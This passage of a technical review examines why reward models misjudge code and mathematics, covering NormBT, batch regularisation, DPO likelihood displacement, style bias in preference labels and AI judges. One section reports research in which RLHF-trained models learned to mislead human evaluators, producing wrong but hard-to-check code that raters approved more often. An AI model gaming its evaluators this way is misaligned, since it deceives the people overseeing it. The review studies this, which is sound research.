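$\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\mu$ is a running mean of the representation distance, updated after each batch to 90% of its old value plus 10% of the batch's average distance. A pair at the average distance therefore has a weight of about 1, while closer pairs have a larger weight and more distant pairs a smaller one. Training treats the weight $v$ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, the model could lower its loss by moving the two vectors apart, because a larger distance would shrink the weight.

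If the running mean is 1.1, the close pair from the table has a weight of 5.5 and the distant pair 0.55, and both gradients at the score layer become 0.68. The score gap then changes by 0.014 for the close pair and 0.14 for the distant pair. NormBT has removed one of the two factors of distance, so the distant pair's gap still changes ten times as much.

Leaving that factor in place is reasonable. In the comparison with equal angles, one NormBT step closes 23% and 27% of the two gaps, whereas ordinary training closed 4% and 50%. Dividing by the square of the distance would favour the close pair instead.

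The correction is only approximate for the rest of the network, where it uses distance in place of a gradient that would take a lot of compute to calculate for every pair. It also changes how strongly a pair affects the model but not the direction of $\Delta h$. A larger weight can help the score layer learn to use a feature related to correctness if the model's vectors contain one, but if $\Delta h$ reflects only an accidental difference between two programs, the model learns that difference instead.

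### The results on RewardBench

On RewardBench, the Reasoning category had both the smallest average representation distance and the smallest average gradient, while the two responses in Chat and Safety pairs were much farther apart. That fits the theory, but these are test pairs. Xie and colleagues showed that distances in the training data vary widely, but they didn't show how many of the close pairs contain a right answer and a subtly wrong one.

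They then trained reward models with and without the correction, using the two base models above and two sets of 80,000 pairs. Unified-Feedback combines several public preference datasets, and Xie and colleagues used a random sample of it. The other set, from the developers of the Skywork reward models, is a smaller and more carefully selected collection. These are the accuracies on Reasoning, in per cent:

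| Base model | Training data | Bradley-Terry | NormBT | Gain |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gemma-2b-it | Unified-Feedback | 75.41 | 80.71 | 5.30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Unified-Feedback | 71.70 | 76.93 | 5.23 |
| gemma-2b-it | Skywork | 77.46 | 80.71 | 3.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Skywork | 67.05 | 74.60 | 7.55 |

The other categories moved by less than 3 points in either direction. The baseline for Llama on Unified-Feedback contains an error, because its published average is 75.24 but its four category scores average 74.70. If the Reasoning score is the wrong figure, the Reasoning gain over that baseline is about 3 points instead of 5.

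Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds, using 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. Average Reasoning accuracy rose from 65.34% to 70.50%, a gain of 5.16 points with an error of ±2.13. If that is a standard error, as their plot of the same runs suggests, a single pair of runs can differ by nearly 5 points by chance, so no single row of the table would be convincing by itself. But four gains out of four, together with the repeated runs, make a real improvement on this test likely.

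As the theory predicts, NormBT's advantage was concentrated at small distances among the RewardBench pairs that only one of the two models ranked correctly. Besides the Go function with `isPrime(n)`, Xie and colleagues give a JavaScript example in which the buggy program checks whether a string starts with a space followed by "I", instead of "I" followed by a space. In another Go program, the only error is that the lowest grade comes out as "E+" instead of "E".

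Several variations on the method, all with gemma-2b-it on Unified-Feedback, help to show which parts matter:

| Training method | Reasoning accuracy, % |
|---|---:|
| Bradley-Terry loss | 75.41 |
| NormBT | 80.71 |
| NormBT without the running mean | 65.04 |
| NormBT with vectors averaged over all tokens | 70.97 |
| NormBT with cosine similarity | 75.37 |
| Bradley-Terry with layer normalisation before the score layer | 73.22 |
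| Bradley-Terry with gradient clipping | 77.96 |
| Bradley-Terry with Hong and colleagues' regulariser | 74.40 |

The two alternative measures of closeness did worse than the distance between last-token vectors, which is the quantity in the exact formula. Layer normalisation didn't help either. It rescales each answer's vector to a standard size, but some pairs are still much closer together than others.

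Without the running mean, the method did 10 points worse than ordinary training. The weight is then $1/\|\Delta h\|$, and the average distance changes a lot during training. If distances grow from 5 to 20, every weight falls to a quarter of its earlier value, which is equivalent to cutting the learning rate by the same factor. The poor result may therefore have come from steps of the wrong overall size. Xie and colleagues describe searching over learning rates for the baselines but not for this variant.

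The result for gradient clipping is harder to explain with this theory. Clipping caps the length of a batch's combined gradient but doesn't change the balance between close and distant pairs within the batch, yet its gain was nearly half of NormBT's. Each method was run only once, so clipping's gain could be chance. It could also mean that part of NormBT's benefit comes from steadier training in general.

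Xie and colleagues also trained briefly, making a single pass over the data, which gives about 310 updates for 80,000 pairs at 256 pairs per update. Doubling the data from 40,000 to 80,000 pairs raised the ordinary gemma model's average from 65.34% to 75.41%, a larger gain than NormBT produced in either setting. If the model learns slowly from close pairs, more data or more passes might remove some of NormBT's advantage.

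### What the Reasoning score hides

Half of the Reasoning score comes from programs with planted bugs, which form near-identical pairs, and the other half comes from mathematics pairs, which are less alike. Xie and colleagues publish only the combined score, so a gain of 5.3 points could be 10.6 points on code and none on mathematics, or the reverse. The concentration of gains at small distances suggests that the improvement came from code, but confirming this would require separate accuracies for code and mathematics.

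Larger reward models had already scored above 90% on planted bugs in 2024. One was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the full Unified-Feedback dataset, and Xie and colleagues used a model matching that description as the judge in their best-of-N test. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.1% on code, but its weak mathematics would lower its Reasoning score to 73.9%, below the 75.41% of the ordinary 2-billion-parameter gemma model. A low Reasoning score therefore doesn't show that a model has trouble with close pairs, and small representation distances don't prevent a larger model from learning to rank them.

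### Natural errors

Xie and colleagues also tested one pair of models on RM-Bench, where the wrong answers contain GPT-4o's own mistakes. The accuracies, in per cent, average over all nine style comparisons for each task:

| RM-Bench task | Bradley-Terry | NormBT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chat | 44.53 | 46.60 |
| Mathematics | 54.04 | 55.81 |
| Code | 50.19 | 50.05 |
| Safety | 82.72 | 83.45 |

Accuracy on code is about chance with or without the correction, and accuracy on mathematics rose by less than 2 points. Hard accuracy rose from 29.49% to 32.46%, while easy accuracy fell from 84.59% to 83.81%. Most of that change reflects a slightly weaker preference for elaborate answers.

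Results from the correctness part of PPE are similar. On MBPP+, a set of short Python problems with tests, accuracy went from 56.07% to 56.09%. On MATH it went from 43.70% to 44.47%, still below the 50% that guessing would give. The largest gain was 1.62 points, on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. The average across the five tests rose by half a point. Scores on RewardBench 2 rose more, from 30.08% to 34.17% overall and from 40.44% to 43.17% on mathematics, but that benchmark has no separate code category.

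Two explanations fit the failure on code. The model's vectors for programs that GPT-4o sampled independently may not be especially close together, in which case NormBT wouldn't have changed the training of comparable pairs very much. Measuring representation distances on RM-Bench would be an easy way to check this, but Xie and colleagues don't report them. Alternatively, the final vector of a 2- or 3-billion-parameter model may contain almost no usable evidence about whether such programs work, and then no weighting of the pairs would help.

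Either way, the distance effect may account for some of the mistakes small models make on planted bugs, because near-identical pairs train them weakly, but it doesn't explain why larger models handle planted bugs well and fail on natural errors. A test on an 8-billion-parameter model, with distances measured for both planted-bug and natural-error pairs, would be more informative than another gain on the Reasoning category.

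### Would the effect survive a different optimiser?

Xie and colleagues trained all their models with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, plus some momentum from earlier steps. Developers of language models more often use Adam or its variant AdamW. For example, *OR Else* (2026) reports using AdamW to train a small scoring network on top of a frozen Llama model.

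Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so multiplying every gradient by ten leaves the step almost unchanged. That should make the running mean in NormBT less important, since Adam would compensate for a gradual change in the average weight.

Adam doesn't automatically restore the balance between pairs, though, because it rescales the batch's gradient only after the contributions from all the pairs have been added together. If a close pair contributes 0.12 and a distant pair contributes 1.24 to the gradient for the same parameters, dividing the total by a common number doesn't change their shares.

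The outcome is different if close and distant pairs affect different parameters. Suppose distant pairs differ only in the first number of the vector, by 2.0, and close pairs differ only in the second, by 0.2. Under SGD, the weight on the first number moves about ten times as fast as the weight on the second, so the score gaps change in a ratio of a hundred to one. Adam divides each weight's update by that weight's typical gradient size, so both weights move at about the same speed and the ratio is ten to one, the same as under NormBT.

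Real training presumably lies between these two cases. The optimiser may explain part of the contrast with larger models that learned planted bugs without any correction, but nobody has separated its effect from those of model size and data. Repeating Xie and colleagues' experiment with AdamW would be an easy first step.

### Limiting the growth of distances

Hong and colleagues start from the same formula but focus on a different problem, the growing distance between the vectors. Because the length of $w$ hardly changes, a reward model can widen its score gaps only by moving the vectors apart or by lining up their difference with $w$. In their experiments, the average distance grew steadily during training, and a minority of pairs ended up very far apart. They argue that this growth makes the model overconfident on its training data and unreliable on new answers.

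Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss. For a batch of $n$ pairs, which contains $2n$ scores, the penalty is

$$\lambda \left( \frac{1}{2n} \sum r \right)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. This is the square of the batch's average score. The reasoning behind it has a gap. Hong and colleagues write that the penalty restrains extreme scores because its pull on each answer is proportional to that answer's score. That would be true of the average of the squared scores. The square of the average pulls every answer in the batch equally, and it is zero for a batch with scores of 50 and −50. Whatever the mechanism, the lengths of the vectors did vary less after training with BSR.

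Hong and colleagues tested BSR with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the Skywork data. Its RM-Bench accuracies, in per cent, are:

| | Bradley-Terry | BSR, $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 62.1 | 60.1 |
| Code | 53.4 | 53.1 |
| Hard | 47.8 | 55.7 |
| Normal | 74.0 | 72.5 |
| Easy | 88.4 | 81.9 |
| Overall | 70.1 | 70.0 |

BSR raised accuracy by 7.9 points on hard comparisons but lowered it by 6.5 points on easy ones. The midpoint of the two accuracies barely moved, from 68.1% to 68.8%, while the style effect fell from 20.3 points to 13.1. Hong and colleagues interpret the gain on hard comparisons as better recognition of subtle differences. The loss on easy comparisons suggests instead that BSR reduced the model's bias toward elaborate answers, which is useful, but did not improve its judgement of mathematics or code.

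BSR acts on the scores of a whole batch without changing the relative weights of its pairs, while NormBT changes those weights but doesn't limit the scores. Neither method had a measurable effect on RM-Bench code.

### Hard pairs and duplicates

Xie and colleagues themselves note that two answers can have a small representation distance either because they differ in a decisive detail that the model has not learned to represent, or because they are near-duplicates with no real difference in quality. Ordinary training gives both kinds of pair little weight, which is harmful for the first kind and desirable for the second, while NormBT raises the weight of both.

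When two summaries differ by one synonym, an annotator may pick between them at random. If their distance is 0.2 and the running mean is 1.1, NormBT multiplies the effect of that choice by 5.5. Over many such pairs, random choices partly cancel out but still add noise. A consistent bias among annotators, such as a preference for longer words, would not cancel out.

Xie and colleagues reply that their datasets are mostly human-annotated or carefully curated and that they dropped pairs with identical ratings. Dropping those pairs removes declared ties but not near-duplicates that a rater happened to score differently. They acknowledge that noisy data would need more care, but they did not test the method on data with deliberately added duplicates.

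Tests can distinguish hard pairs of programs from near-duplicates. A pair is hard if a one-letter difference makes one program fail a test, and a near-duplicate if the programs differ only in a variable's name. A developer could therefore apply the extra weight only to pairs whose labels come from tests.

Another approach is to choose weights by their expected effect instead of by distance. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how giving more weight to each training pair in the Skywork data would change the loss on each part of RM-Bench, uses these estimates to calculate a weight for each pair, and then retrains the model. This could in principle leave useless duplicates at a low weight, but it needs a benchmark that represents the desired behaviour, and a model tuned to RM-Bench needs a different test afterwards.

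### The related effect in direct preference optimisation

Near-identical pairs also cause problems in direct preference optimisation (DPO), where an answer's score comes from the probability the language model gives to its text. The loss has the Bradley-Terry form, so training widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Both log-probabilities can fall as the gap widens, provided that the rejected answer's falls further.

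Pal and colleagues reported in 2024 that the chosen answer often becomes less likely when the two answers differ by only a few tokens. Their variant, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer's probability drops below its value under the reference model. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes DPO-Positive's aim as keeping likelihoods high for pairs with small edit distances, where a few insertions, deletions or substitutions turn one answer into the other.

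Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, traced the problem to what they call gradient entanglement. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After a small training step, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_c \approx C\left(\|g_c\|^2 - \langle g_c, g_r\rangle\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_r \approx C\left(\langle g_c, g_r\rangle - \|g_r\|^2\right),$$

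where $C$ is positive and $\langle g_c, g_r\rangle$ is the inner product, which is large when the gradients point the same way. Suppose $\|g_c\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_r\|^2 = 1.44$ and the inner product is 1.1. The chosen answer's log-probability then falls by $0.10C$ and the rejected answer's by $0.34C$. The gap has widened by $0.24C$, as the loss requires, but the model is now less likely to write the answer it was supposed to learn.

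Shared tokens make the inner product large. Yuan and colleagues analysed two answers that differ in one token in the middle. Under a simplified model of the probabilities, one training step doesn't change the probabilities of the tokens before the difference. In the chosen answer, it makes the differing token more likely and the shared tokens after it less likely. The total fall grows with the length of the shared ending.

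Yuan and colleagues checked this by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answer was a single word, the correct label became more likely. When both answers continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the correct answer became less likely, and the drop was larger with the longer ending. But even when the correct answer became less likely, the measured gradients did not meet the theory's condition for a drop. The researchers attribute this mismatch to the approximation.

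Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, disputed that edit distance is the right measure. They produced a fall in the chosen answer's probability, which they call "likelihood displacement", using answers of only one token. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely. Yuan and colleagues' theorem for single tokens predicts that the chosen token's probability should rise, but it assumes fixed hidden vectors and equal starting probabilities on several tokens. Razin and colleagues trained the whole model after first teaching it the preferred answer.

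Their alternative measure adds up the hidden vectors at every position. If $H_c$ and $H_r$ are these sums for the two answers, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \|H_c\|^2.$$

Razin and colleagues ranked pairs by this score, trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and found that the chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores. Neither edit distance nor the inner product of the two last-token vectors predicted this drop in probability, so a plausible measure of similarity can fail to identify the pairs that cause it. The result doesn't refute NormBT's measure, which is a distance, because two long vectors can have a large inner product and still lie far apart.

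Razin and colleagues tried to use DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests, but the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the training pairs, both answers were refusals, and training moved probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. It also raised refusal rates more than adding a loss term that directly rewards the chosen answer.

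Discarding similar pairs is the opposite of what Xie and colleagues recommend, but models trained with DPO and scalar reward models are used differently. A model trained with DPO writes answers, so the absolute probability of a good answer matters. A scalar reward model only ranks answers, so if training lowers the chosen answer's score by 1 and the rejected answer's by 3, the ranking improves and the drop in the chosen answer's score does no harm. Likelihood displacement is therefore no reason to remove near-identical programs from a reward model's training data.

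## The view that preference labels teach style more than correctness

The Bradley-Terry loss does not measure correctness. It trains the reward model to predict the recorded labels from any feature of the text that helps. In ordinary preference data, the argument goes, length, formatting and a confident tone predict the winner better than correctness does, because raters notice them at a glance but need time and skill to check a proof or a program. On this view, a reward model that prefers a polished wrong solution has fitted its data properly, and a different loss would not help.

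### What the loss extracts from labels

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the loss recovers in a simple case. For each prompt $x$, the chosen answer comes from one distribution, $p_+$, and the rejected answer comes independently from another, $p_-$. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the score of an answer $y$ becomes

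$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)},$$

plus a constant for each prompt. An answer scores well if it is more common among chosen answers than among rejected ones. Correctness raises the score only as far as it makes an answer more likely to turn up on the chosen side.

A small example has two cues. Suppose every training pair contains one correct and one wrong answer, and one of the two is longer. The winner is the correct answer in 60% of pairs and the longer answer in 70%, and among winners the two properties are independent. A model that can see both properties gives each a weight equal to its log odds:

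$$w_{\text{correct}} = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41, \qquad w_{\text{longer}} = \log\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

A longer wrong answer scores 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44 higher than a shorter correct one, so its modelled probability of winning is $\sigma(0.44) \approx 0.61$. Counting pairs gives the same result, since the longer wrong answer wins in 28% of the data (0.4 × 0.7) and the shorter correct one wins in 18% (0.6 × 0.3). Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so it chooses the longer wrong answer every time, even though the labels prefer it in only 61% of these pairs.

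The example also shows a weakness in the argument, because a preference for length can't by itself explain how reward models performed on code. The example's reward model recognises correct answers perfectly, so it ranks every pair correctly when the lengths are equal. On RM-Bench it would score 100% on easy and normal comparisons and 0% on hard ones. The scalar models of 2024 also did much better on easy comparisons than on hard ones, but on code they were close to guessing even when both answers had the same style.

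A fuller version of the argument is that labels like these do little to train a model to judge correctness. In the example, a model that knows nothing has an average loss of 0.693. Learning to use length lowers it to 0.611, and learning to use correctness as well lowers it only to 0.594. The second reduction is about a fifth the size of the first and far harder to achieve, since a network can infer length from almost any feature of a response, while judging correctness may require following a whole program. If the model gives correctness only a small weight, the many small differences between independently written programs can outweigh it, even when the layout matches.

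### The cues in one widely used dataset

The 70% in the example is high for length alone. *Patterning in Practice* cites earlier counts in which the longer answer was chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs, depending on the dataset. If length and correctness each predicted the winner 60% of the time, their weights would be equal, so the argument holds only if formatting and tone add to the effect of length, or if correctness predicts the winner less than 60% of the time. How often correctness predicts the winner is hard to measure because most preference datasets don't record which answer was right.

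Xie and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both used the Skywork collection for training. About 30% of its pairs come from a source called Magpie Ultra, in which an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen answers and a base model, which has had no training as an assistant, wrote the rejected ones. One prompt is a question about the probability of getting fewer heads than tails in ten coin flips. The chosen answer has a heading for each step. The rejected answer is missing symbols, puts the probability at about 25%, and then runs on into stray markers like those that separate chat turns.

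A reward model can rank this pair correctly without doing any probability. Checking the calculation might even make it more likely to rank the pair wrongly, because the chosen answer's list of favourable outcomes leaves out the case of no heads. The full list gives 386 outcomes out of 1,024, or 37.7%. The label is reasonable as a judgement of overall quality, but it doesn't train the model to check whether a well-presented calculation is complete.

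This source also resembles the case Pukdee and colleagues analyse, in which good and bad answers come from separate generators. The ideal score for such pairs measures how much more likely the instruction-tuned model is than the base model to write a given answer. A mistake typical of instruction-tuned models would therefore score well. This is consistent with the RM-Bench results, where the right and wrong programs are both typical GPT-4o output and reward models could barely distinguish them.

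### What human raters miss

The argument would fail if raters reliably caught errors, because correctness would then predict their choices well. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this on news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and a different group rated the overall quality of the same texts. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source had much less effect.

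In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the language models write either cautiously or with great authority. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, with instructions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, and the three researchers annotated a subset themselves as a reference. These are the percentages of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
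|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Perceived assertiveness also correlated with overall quality at 0.68, although better answers may simply sound more assured. The researchers checked roughly 60 answers per tone, so the rise in their error rate from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance, but the gap between the crowdworkers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% for assertive answers is much too large to be. None of the tasks involved mathematics or code, where a rater may be more suspicious and can sometimes run a test.

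In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave ten students with Python experience up to ten minutes per program to decide whether it solved a competition-style problem. The students could run the program and write their own tests, and they earned more for correct verdicts. Even so, they misjudged 31.3% of programs from a model that had only learned to imitate correct solutions.

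The researchers then trained that model further with reinforcement learning and showed the students its new programs. Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness hardly changed. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students approved 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the rise.

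In one pair of wrong programs, the earlier version passed 58.3% of the problem's full test set but usually failed the first test a student wrote. The later version passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the students tried. Its code was harder to read, with nested conditions and no helper functions, and the students relied on a few simple tests because they couldn't follow the logic. The code therefore misled them by being hard to read, whereas tidy formatting misleads reward models on RM-Bench.

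In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem, rather than using a Bradley-Terry model. They chose this rule as a stand-in for human raters after a pilot in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule correlated at 0.59 with the students' verdicts, while different students' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other and true correctness correlated at 0.49 with the verdicts. The experiment shows that raters let wrong code through and that training on an imitation of their habits makes this worse, but it doesn't show what a reward model would learn from their labels.

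A parallel experiment on questions about long passages trained models with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. Raters had three minutes per answer, and their approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

Purely random carelessness would do less damage than a shared habit, such as trusting an assertive tone, because random flips weaken every cue alike instead of adding a new one. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when experimenters had swapped their recorded preferences, and that reward models absorbed the resulting noise without any visible change in standard metrics. The two-cue example suggests why accuracy can hold up. If a random 20% of all labels flip, the probability that the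 longer wrong answer wins falls from 0.61 to 0.57, so the two answers stay in the same order.

### Votes after running the code

Raters who only read code judge it without seeing what the program does. For *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a site where users submit a request, receive programs from two anonymous models, and can run, test and edit both before voting. The site collected more than 14,000 conversations over five months. The researchers kept the 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two turns in which code had run.

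They then asked 15 language models to predict the votes, first from the conversation and code alone and then with the execution outputs added, such as logs and screenshots. The judges chose between the first answer, the second answer and a tie, so guessing gives about 33%. Agreement with the human votes, in per cent:

| Judge | All tasks, code only | All tasks, with outputs | Problem solving, code only | Problem solving, with outputs |
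|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 | 52.2 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 | 43.8 | 57.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7 | 64.1 | 57.3 | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 57.9 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 54.5 |

Thirteen of the 15 judges agreed with people more often when they had the outputs. The two exceptions are both InternVL3 models. They still improved on problem solving, so they may have handled screenshots badly.

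Part of the improvement surely concerns looks, since many requests were for web pages and games, and a screenshot shows whether a page is attractive. Problem solving, which covers algorithms and logic, is more relevant to correctness. In Zhuo and colleagues' figures, the seven proprietary judges gained an average of 9.2 points on problem solving, compared with 6.3 on games and 4.7 on web design, although the paper describes the problem-solving gains as smaller. The judges gained more only on diagrams, where the average was 14.7 points.

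So the outputs contain information about people's preferences that these judges did not get from the code. That supports the suspicion that labels based on reading alone leave out much of what matters. The evidence is indirect, because no group of users voted on the same programs without running them. All 15 judges also write out their verdicts, so the results don't test scalar reward models specifically.

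### Labels written by AI judges

When a language model writes the labels, its habits replace those of human raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a much larger successor to the Skywork collection, gives a reason besides cost for using one: annotators may lack the expertise for some mathematics and coding questions. It compares four ways of labelling with a reference set of careful human labels, split into uncontroversial ("objective") pairs and debatable ("subjective") ones. Agreement in per cent:

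| Labelling method | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---:|---:|
| Language model alone | 75 | 63 |
| People without AI tools | 81 | 76 |
| Language model with human curation | 87 | 77 |
| The same, with retrieval of relevant examples | 93 | 84 |

The language model alone did worst, even on the objective pairs, where 75% of its labels agreed with the reference. The comparison favours people somewhat because people made the reference labels. "Objective" here means uncontroversial, not verified by a test, so the 75% is not a direct estimate of a judge's accuracy on mathematics or code.

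A correct label can also rest on a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared model judges' written critiques with human critiques of the same answers and found that 20 to 30% of correct preferences typically came with a flawed critique. The figure was 26.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. In one example, a judge called two answers on the French Revolution equally accurate and preferred the first for its structure. The human critic also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors.

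Those percentages depend on an automatic similarity measure that the researchers checked on only 49 examples. A critique could count as flawed even if it pointed out a different but real fault. The percentages also come from general preference data. On mathematics problems, where a judge can't reach the right result by picking one of two options, correct results with invalid reasoning were very rare.

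The reward model is trained on the judge's label but not its critique, so a correct label given for the wrong reason does no harm in that pair. The harm comes from pairs where the better-organised answer is the wrong one. Suppose a judge properly checks 30% of these pairs and picks the better-organised answer in the rest. Its labels then favour the wrong answer 70% of the time, and a reward model that fits them will always rank that answer first. If the judge checked 70% of the pairs instead, the reward model would always rank the correct answer first, provided it could recognise one, and would be more reliable than the judge. Whether AI labels are good enough for technical work therefore depends on how often the judge checks these pairs, which an overall agreement rate doesn't show.

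### Removing the cue

If preference labels teach style more than correctness, a reward model should judge mathematics and code better once training stops rewarding style. *Patterning in Practice* tests this in the most detail so far, by retraining a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on reweighted Skywork pairs. The weights were chosen to raise the loss on RM-Bench's easy comparisons and lower it on the hard ones. If a weight was negative, the chosen and rejected answers were swapped. A coarse version of the method targeted the three difficulty levels overall, and a fine version targeted each level within each task.

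Averaged over five runs, the coarse version raised hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered easy accuracy by 14.0. Overall accuracy changed by only −0.4 points. Most of the gain on hard comparisons came from chat, where accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9%. The results for mathematics and code, in per cent, were:

| Task | Weights | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | Ordinary | 21.4 | 60.6 | 88.7 |
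| Mathematics | Coarse | 35.2 | 58.4 | 77.3 |
| Mathematics | Fine | 44.1 | 58.8 | 71.5 |
| Code | Ordinary | 29.1 | 52.2 | 73.0 |
| Code | Coarse | 29.4 | 52.9 | 73.2 |
| Code | Fine | 31.2 | 52.0 | 70.9 |

In mathematics, the fine weights cut the style effect from 33.7 points to 13.7. The midpoint of the two accuracies rose by less than 3 points, and accuracy at equal style fell slightly. The model therefore lost more than half of its style bias without getting better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Hong and colleagues' penalty on batch scores had much the same result, which makes it less likely that this outcome is specific to one method.

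Code is less informative because the method barely reduced the style effect there, from 22.0 points to 19.9, so the experiment can't show how the model would judge code without it. Perhaps the Skywork data contain too few pairs in which a plain working program is preferred to an elaborate broken one. If so, no set of weights could have taught the model the distinction.

The authors also tried weights based only on the difference in length. They gave less weight to pairs with a longer chosen answer and more to pairs with a longer rejected one, on the same overall scale as the coarse weights. In a single run, hard accuracy rose from 42.0% to 72.0% and easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 46.3%, so the model had come to prefer short answers. Accuracy at equal style fell by 3.3 points. The RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 for the coarse weights in the same run. The authors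 didn't tune this baseline, and gentler length weights might have done better. Still, the result shows that a method can easily reach high hard accuracy by reversing a bias.

Users sometimes want a particular style, so a reward model shouldn't ignore style completely. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote prompts that each call for one of four differently styled answers, and checked that all the mathematics and code answers were correct. The best scalar model in their main results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, preferred the requested style in 65.9% of comparisons on reasoning prompts. Its scores evidently still depended partly on fixed style preferences, regardless of the prompt.

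New data has achieved far more than reweighting old data. *Patterning in Practice* reproduces RM-Bench results for the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The best model in the series, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters trained on data from a pool of 40 million preference pairs, scored 93.5% on hard comparisons, 96.9% on normal ones and 97.6% on easy ones. Each figure averages four tasks equally, so the model must have scored at least 87.6% on code at equal style, even if it was perfect on the other three tasks, compared with 60.5% for the best model in the 2024 results.

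The weakness of the 2024 models on this test was therefore not a fixed limit of scalar models of that size. The result fits the view that the data caused the weakness, but it doesn't show that the labels in particular did. The new collection is also hundreds of times larger than the old one and covers different prompts. At that size, it could include problems similar to those in RM-Bench, which come from public sources.

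### Pairs with no difference in style

One objection to this view is that a preference for style can't favour either of two programs that differ by one letter, yet Xie and colleagues' small models misjudged such pairs.

The objection holds for those errors. The view about labels can explain them only in its fuller form, in which ordinary labels taught the model too little about what a working program looks like. That form is hard to distinguish from the claim that near-identical pairs contribute too little to training, since both predict a weak signal for correctness.

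Planted bugs are less of a problem for this view when the models are larger. In the two-cue example, the length term cancels when the answers are equally long, and the remaining 0.41 is enough to rank the correct answer first. A heavy weight on style and a slight weight on correctness could therefore produce the 2024 scores on both kinds of code pair, but so could a mere reaction to unlikely tokens. Testing the Gemma model on minimally repaired GPT-4o programs, before and after reweighting, could help distinguish these two explanations.

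## The view that one forward pass cannot check a solution

Better labels help only if the reward model can determine which label each answer should get. Some researchers doubt that a scalar model can do this for mathematics and code. Finding an error may require redoing a derivation or tracing a program through its loops, and a scalar model must do that in one forward pass, a single run through the network's layers.

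A single forward pass involves a great deal of arithmetic, but the number of layers is fixed and each layer works from the results of the layers below. This limits how many steps the model can carry out when each step depends on the previous one. A generative reward model gets around this limit by writing out its check. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so a check of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 passes, and later passes can use results that earlier ones wrote down.

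The limit matters less when an answer includes its intermediate results. A mathematical solution that shows its working does this, so the model can compare each line with the lines before it. A program doesn't show the values its variables take when it runs, so the reader has to run the code mentally to see that a rounding function returns 14 for 14.5. If this view is right, scalar models should misjudge code more often than worked mathematics.

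### Training a model to write the check

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) scored solutions using ordinary text prediction. In the simplest version, the model reads a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and is trained to predict the right word. The score is the probability of "Yes". The model writes no reasoning in this version, so it does hardly more computation than a scalar model.

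The fuller version writes a step-by-step check before the verdict. Because a written check can contain mistakes of its own, the researchers sample 32 checks and average the results:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i), \qquad K = 32,$$

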